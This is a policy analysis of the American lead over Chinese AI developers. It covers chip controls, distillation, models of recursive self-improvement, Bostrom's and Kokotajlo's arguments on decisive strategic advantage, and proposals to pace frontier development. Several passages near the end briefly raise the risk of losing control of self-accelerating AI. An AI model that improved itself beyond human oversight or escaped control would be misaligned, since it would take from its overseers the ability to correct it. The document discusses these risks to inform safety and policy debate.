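| Rented abroad | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |
| Rented and smuggled | 2.7 months | 4.5 months |

If the lag starts at six and a half months, losing all of these chips would lengthen it to about nine to 11 months, and losing only the rented ones would lengthen it to about eight to nine. A nine-month lag is therefore plausible even if distillation continues as before, but only if the new rules are very effective.

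Chinese AI companies may still have ways to get computing power. Mint reports that middlemen could lease it in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and that a large number of Nvidia's H200 chips are said to be in Hong Kong. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also have large stockpiles. But Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it can now track where its chips are. Smaller companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai are in more danger, because they make no profit and need new models to raise money. Since these companies built several of China's best models, China's lag could grow more than the average loss of chips would suggest.

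In the longer term, the forecast depends on when China can make enough good chips itself. The AI Futures Project expects significant production in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States strictly enforces controls on chipmaking equipment. It thinks enforcement could decide whether the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says Chinese planners expect catching up on chips to take ten years.

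Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 forecasts a much larger lead in one of its two scenarios for 2028. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead if Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation, but only a few months ahead if it doesn't. Anthropic cites a study estimating that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. By the formula, that ratio gives a lead of 11 months with 15-fold growth and 18 months with fivefold growth, even assuming Chinese developers learn nothing from American ones. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 25 with fivefold growth, or 225 with 15-fold growth. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore possible under favourable assumptions, but the upper half would require something more, such as AI that speeds up the leader's research.

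### What acceleration does to a gap

Suppose the follower is six months behind and both sides gain 14 ECI points a year, so the gap is seven points. The leader then doubles its pace for a year. The table compares a follower that never speeds up with one that doubles its pace six months after the leader does.

| Time | Gap in points | Months behind, looking back | Months to reach the leader's score |
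|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| After 6 months, follower at its old pace | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| After 12 months, follower still at its old pace | 21 | 9 | 18 |
| After 12 months, follower doubled its pace at 6 months | 14 | 6 | 6 |

If the follower copies the acceleration after its usual delay, the gap in points doubles but the lag stays at six months. Research automation therefore lengthens the lag only if followers take longer than usual to copy it.

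In the second row, the backward-looking lag is unchanged six months after the leader speeds up, because the follower has only just reached the score the leader had when the acceleration began. A lag of six to seven months in November 2026 is therefore compatible with an acceleration that started in the summer, though the gap in points would show it sooner.

### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

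Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop in which better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms produce better AI. They look for the point where this loop becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if developers stop adding researchers and chips. That happens if

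return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of algorithms on AI at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven ECI points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived, which makes the loop's strength about 0.6.

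This result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop is already self-sustaining. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, the threshold rises. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI and employs two of the economists, describes the calibration as a very loose first draft and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

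A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up algorithmic progress. In the simplest version of the model, with constant elasticities, a loop with a strength of 0.6 would eventually make progress 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as with no loop.

The paper doesn't estimate gaps between developers, but its model helps identify what would widen them. If a developer releases its AI models, they speed up its rivals' research too. The developer keeps the research advantage to itself if it doesn't release its best model or has enough chips to run many more copies. Epoch AI considers this advantage an unpredictable factor that could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stays the same.

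Bottlenecks could end the acceleration early. Research may run short of human judgement, data or chips for experiments, and some improvements have natural limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, which AI can make at most twice as fast if they are already 50% efficient. Doubling effective compute in a way that rivals couldn't copy would give a one-time addition of three to five months to a lead.

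### Whether automation is already widening gaps

Developers report large gains from using AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company's coding agent appeared. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that engineers merge eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024 and that Mythos made staff roughly four times as productive.

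These figures come from a company that sells coding agents, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Technical workers in METR's survey reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The difference matters for the 15% threshold because a gain of 9% per ECI point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, a little more than a year of progress, whereas a twofold gain over the same span would be only about 4% per point.

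OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, roughly two-fifths of a junior researcher's daily pay. Willison guesses that the sharp rise in late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra, which customers couldn't use until September. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had more than a month of help from a model that no rival could use. But the chart doesn't measure what the agents achieved.

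AI models did less well in a direct test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimates, according to The Decoder, that each further 1% takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of compute each, enough to pay people for about a 4% speedup, and the models made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already optimised thoroughly, so the easy improvements were gone. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) discusses the common view that agents have so far found mainly the easy improvements.

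Meta and xAI both moved slightly closer to the frontier between June and mid-August, while the frontier rose no faster than before. This is some evidence that automation was not yet widening gaps. If it were, we would expect American developers with plenty of chips but weaker models, like these two, to fall further behind too. They are a better test than Chinese developers because export controls and defences against distillation don't explain their lags.

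So there was no visible effect by the end of the summer. The larger American lead in November could be a first sign of one, but it could also have come from chip restrictions, distillation defences or the release of models that developers had held back.

### Slower progress and later releases

Many people in Washington assume that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the country is six to nine months ahead and that every month counts. ChinaTalk disagrees. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers, so slowing those developers down would slow China too.

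ChinaTalk expects limits on developers' compute, or on their use of AI for research, to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. It expects longer delays before release to preserve the true lead and perhaps extend it.

Gan's model of copying can be used to check both forecasts. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, while the follower gains seven from its own research and seven from copying, so the gap stays at seven points. If the leader halves its pace, the gap shrinks to 2.6 points after a year and keeps shrinking, but the follower never gets ahead. If the follower instead gains ten points a year from its own research and only four from copying, it overtakes the leader about 18 months after the slowdown. ChinaTalk's first conclusion therefore depends on how fast Chinese developers would advance without copying, which nobody has measured directly.

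Under the second policy, developers who used to release models immediately release nothing for six months, then release everything six months late. By the end of the pause, a follower with seven points of its own research has come within 1.5 points of the best public model. However, the leader's internal models have kept improving, so the true gap has grown from seven points to 8.5. China would therefore appear to have nearly caught up while it was actually falling further behind. The true gap eventually settles at 14 points, or 12 months.

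This may partly explain why Kimi K3 looked so close in July 2026. The calculation assumes that followers learn only from released models. Theft, leaks and departing researchers would make the delay less effective.

Less effective distillation should also widen the gap, but defences against it may not last. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude, and some sell customers' prompts and answers as training data. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. Distillation is only one way of following the leader, so stopping it completely would probably leave China less than 13 to 14 months behind.

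### The record so far

Few dated forecasts have come due, but some can already be compared with events.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Lag of 3–6 months and shrinking; no lasting Chinese lead by 2030 | Mixed; 2030 open | Sells security intelligence |
| AI Futures Project | Lag of 3–6 months through 2028 | At or just above the range | Favours stricter chip controls |
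| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Little narrowing for 2–3 years | Holding | Sells no AI models; Google DeepMind helped fund its index |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lead of 12–24 months or a few months in 2028, depending on policy | Open | Sells competing models and campaigns for the policies |
| Elon Musk, June 2026 | A Chinese model matches Claude Fable in early 2027 | Open | Owns a rival developer |
| Tang Jie of Z.ai, June 2026 | The same, but sooner | Not met in Epoch's September table | Runs a Chinese developer |
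| scaling01, July 2026 | Overtaking in 2027 on Artificial Analysis, never on the ECI | Going badly on the first index, holding on the second | None stated |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Lag of up to nine months | Open | News outlet |

Recorded Future's forecast shows why forecasters should name their measure in advance. It used ratings like Arena's, on which the gap had become very small by March 2026, but the lag on the ECI has not clearly shrunk. Recorded Future also expected Chinese models to lead at times or in some areas, and Kimi K3 did lead in web-page design.

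Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, so a constant seven-month lag would end in January 2027, which is close to Musk's forecast. According to Mint, Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had quoted him as saying that the gap might be widening. His company has since delayed its releases because it lacks chips, which makes his earlier view look more plausible.

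Anthropic's two scenarios will be hard to score because it gave them no probabilities and a lag of eight to 11 months fits neither. The measures it asked for are now partly in place. If Anthropic is right about their effect, the lag should rise well above seven months during 2027, once Chinese developers release models trained under the new restrictions.

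## Judging whether a lead would be decisive

Most forecasts of the American lead over China range from a few months to about a year. The value of such a lead depends on what its holder could do with it. In the extreme case, it would give its holder what Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage without using it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't try to conquer the world with them, whether or not it could have.

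### How long a lead one project needs

Bostrom compares the lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will finish it before its nearest rival starts. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy the leader, and several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

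Takeoffs that last months or years are harder to judge. Bostrom expects progress to speed up after what he calls the crossover, when an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. He thinks this makes a decisive advantage more likely "even if the takeoff is not fast".

Suppose a project's capability doubles every year before the crossover and every month after it. A rival six months behind begins with about 70% of the leader's capability. But when the rival reaches the crossover, the leader is six doublings past it and 64 times as capable. The leader might then be able to stop its rivals from ever finishing.

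The example assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader during those six months and that the acceleration is very steep. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI's contribution to AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

### Thirty years ahead in the industrial era

Many people who doubt Bostrom's scenario expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with steady progress across many projects, but 10 to 100 times faster. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) accepts this view and still puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. Its argument has three main premises.

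1. In the industrial era, a power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have dominated the world.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much.
3. An AI project could gain such a lead by keeping its innovations to itself.

To support the first premise, Kokotajlo pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910.

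The third premise doesn't require a project to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because the project can use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secrets. Say the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the leading project finds ten more that it keeps secret, and the second project finds eight. After three years the leader has 300 ideas, the second project has 294, and a project without secrets has 270. The leader has the most, but it is only about three weeks ahead of the second project.

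Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would stay mostly the same. He also thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years. One critic replied that a project that sells nothing can't buy much, so competitors that trade would outgrow it. Kokotajlo suggested a government could tax the booming economy to pay for the project.

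A few months later, he realized he had made a serious mistake in his argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If we measure technology in years of industrial-era progress, a decisive lead is 30 years. A project that starts three years ahead has secrets worth three years of that progress. If progress then speeds up tenfold, its rivals can cover that distance in less than four months. To stay three calendar years ahead, the project would need secrets worth 30 years of industrial-era progress.

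Whether it can get them depends on where the faster progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Likewise, a project's lead in time stays the same if every project makes all its own discoveries and hides them. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows slightly, while the lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

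He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the 20th century. He still believed that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common and that one could be decisive, but he no longer believed that it would probably last. He still thought a decisive advantage was more likely than in earlier eras, because leaks may not keep up with research. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for such an advantage.

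By Kokotajlo's measure, a lead of seven months would be decisive only if technology advanced about 50 times as fast as in the industrial era. The lead would also have to be in technology generally, because a country whose AI models are seven months behind isn't necessarily seven months behind in missiles or shipbuilding.

The first premise also has a problem. One reader objected that a German army moved from 1939 to 1910 would lose the trade and industry that supplied it, because the factories of 1910 couldn't produce enough fuel for its tanks or suitable steel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could seize western Europe first, or reorganise its economy within a year or two, but conceded he might be wrong. The objection applies to AI too, because the United States relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines to stay ahead.

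Real wars give mixed evidence. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the Gulf War to argue that a lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. The reader who raised the supply problem pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had an overwhelming technological advantage and still failed politically. Governing a country is harder than destroying its army, and world domination would presumably require both.

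### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also dominate without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research group that studies advanced AI, considers whether the leading AI country's economy could grow until every other economy was negligible by comparison.

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. Forethought argues that this could end with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives

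*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Forethought calls this superexponential growth. The table follows two economies that don't trade or copy from each other. The larger one initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller one at 4%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
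| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite two months later, so physical limits would have to stop its growth before then. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow like a single large economy. If the United States kept its present share of about 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks AI could get the United States there, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. (Its share can't grow eightfold from 25%, but multiplying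 the ratio of its output to everyone else's by eight gives 73%.) The United States and its allies already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, so a country that cut off trade would lose a lot of output. Forethought replies that the loss might be brief. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. If its economy doubled every few weeks, it would soon recover what it lost.

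Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have the robots. A government would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it did, but doubts that the United States would block sales to other democracies. It thinks democracies are more likely to form a bloc that excludes authoritarian countries, with today's chip controls as a first step.

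Members of such a bloc might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Forethought's second argument is that a country could gain a decisive lead by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than any other. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the resources in space, so its share might not rise. Space could still make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up, but a leader that had already claimed 90%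 of the solar system would keep its advantage.

A single company would find this much harder. In Forethought's example, a company with the only frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world before a rival appears nine months later, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. With the one-year doubling time Forethought first expected after AGI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Forethought later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might already have improved far beyond AGI by then.

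### Whether a lead compounds or erodes

In Gan's model of copying, the leader's advantage in research speed is fixed. Suppose instead that it grows with the gap, because a richer leader can buy more chips and do more research. If *β* is the strength of this feedback and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes, then

yearly change in the gap = (*β* − *δ*) × gap

Say the leader starts with twice the follower's income, a gap of one doubling. If feedback adds 40% to the gap each year and copying removes 10%, the gap grows by 30% a year. After five years it is 3.7 doublings, and the leader has 13 times the follower's income. If feedback instead adds 10% and copying removes 40%, the leader is only 12% richer after five years.

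*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, studies the same question with a more detailed model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a gap that feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. His model tracks how good each side's AI is, how widely each side's economy uses AI, and how much hardware each side has. He also varies how quickly investment responds to productivity and whether a hardware shortage limits AI use.

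A lead can compound in three ways. Better AI can speed up AI research, use in the economy can produce data that improves the AI, or income from AI can pay for hardware that rivals can't match. The last can work even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because a follower that copies every model may still lack the chips to run enough copies.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* simulated 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40% to 60% of them, depending on the length of the initial lead and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. AI was speeding up its own development in 96% of these cases. Only 82 combinations produced such a lead without that feedback, nearly all through hardware. The median time to reach such a lead was about ten years with self-accelerating research and 14.5 years without it.

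The 40% to 60% depends on which assumptions Sytsma chose to include and how often, so it isn't a probability. He also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, works reliably and stays under control, although he finds that a decisive advantage is still possible if it replaces them only partly. His most useful result may be that weak action taken early generally worked better than strong action taken late. When the leader was already five times as rich, slowing its research and restricting its hardware prevented a decisive outcome in over 90% of the cases without self-accelerating research, but in only 12% of those with it.

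### From a better model to power

A better model gives its owner power only once people use it for something. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slight lead in frontier AI becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too.

The first requirement for a decisive lead is enough chips to run the model widely. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's advantage in AI compute, about nine times China's, matters more than its lead of a few months in research. With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China spent half its compute on research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. If four American developers each matched it, the ratio would be 14.

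The leader then has to build what its AI workers design. Suppose a new drone takes two years to design and three years to put into mass production. AI that makes design ten times faster cuts the total from five years to 3.2. A rival with slower designers but better factories could finish first. This bottleneck would matter less if robots could build the factories, which is why Forethought's argument depends on automating physical work.

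Armed forces also have to change how they train and fight, and Horowitz's work on adoption capacity suggests that some do this much more slowly than others. If both sides need five years to put a new weapon into service, a seven-month lead in models gives at most a seven-month lead in weapons, which the leader would lose if its procurement took seven months longer. A short lead may matter more for cyberattacks, which require little manufacturing.

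Rivals may not wait for the leader to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines two assumptions behind the case for a race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. A rival that believed both would have a strong reason to attack before the leader finished. The paper therefore argues that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. It also argues that a race would raise the risks of losing control of the AI and of weakening liberal democracy.

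*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. This result assumes they play only once. In a repeated game, cooperation can survive if each side can detect sabotage and punish it later.

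### How far ahead is far enough

The practical question in late 2026 is whether the American lead is long enough to let developers slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI's growing role in its own development could outrun people's ability to control it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

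Chinese models trail by six or seven months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. However, his limit depends on how long China would need to catch up if American developers stopped. For a gap of six and a half months, Gan's model gives about 13 months if copying had provided four fifths of China's speed, and nine if it had provided half. Adding two months for withheld models, as ChinaTalk does, raises these figures to about 17 and 12 months. An extra year is therefore possible under favourable assumptions, but two years isn't.

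The measures now under discussion would cause much shorter delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help develop its successors. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long such rules would delay two milestones, on the generous assumption that they cover every model improvement.

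| Proposal or aim | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Amodei's extra time | 1–2 years before critical capabilities | Not specified |
| Lifland's condition for very low risk | Many years | Many years |

The first two delays fit within the present lead even if China doesn't slow down. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that fear of losing the lead is a weak objection to a waiting period of this length, and that such a period would provide only a fraction of the time Amodei wants.

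Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

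Anthropic argues that the countries which build the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them. It also argues that authoritarian governments have historically needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, a limit that AI could remove. This is a serious reason to care who leads, but it doesn't establish how many months of lead are necessary. Bauschard agrees that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves, but says Amodei has asserted but not shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

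*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Donald Trump, who opposes slowing down, as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If that were literally true, almost any risk of losing the lead would be too high. It would be closest to the truth if a small lead quickly compounded into a decisive one. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to be most dangerous in that situation.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow frontier research somewhat without falling behind China, while it continues to deploy AI. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. A slowdown might also be less damaging than it seems, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. Developers could use the extra time to protect their models, because a lead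 would be of little use if China could steal the weights.

ChinaTalk also argues that the United States could regulate its developers without an agreement with China, because Chinese developers would then have less American work to follow. The main weakness of both arguments is that the advantages they rely on could shrink. China might pool its chips, export controls might fail, or Chinese developers might depend less on American models than ChinaTalk suggests.

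The US government has no agreed figure for how large a lead is enough. Qian reads its policies as implying "the larger, the better". She thinks the question is largely psychological, because people who fear losing can always find another Chinese strength to worry about. Without a threshold, opponents of regulation can argue indefinitely that the US must get ahead first. A larger lead also isn't always safer, since a rival has the most reason to sabotage the leader when it thinks the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage.
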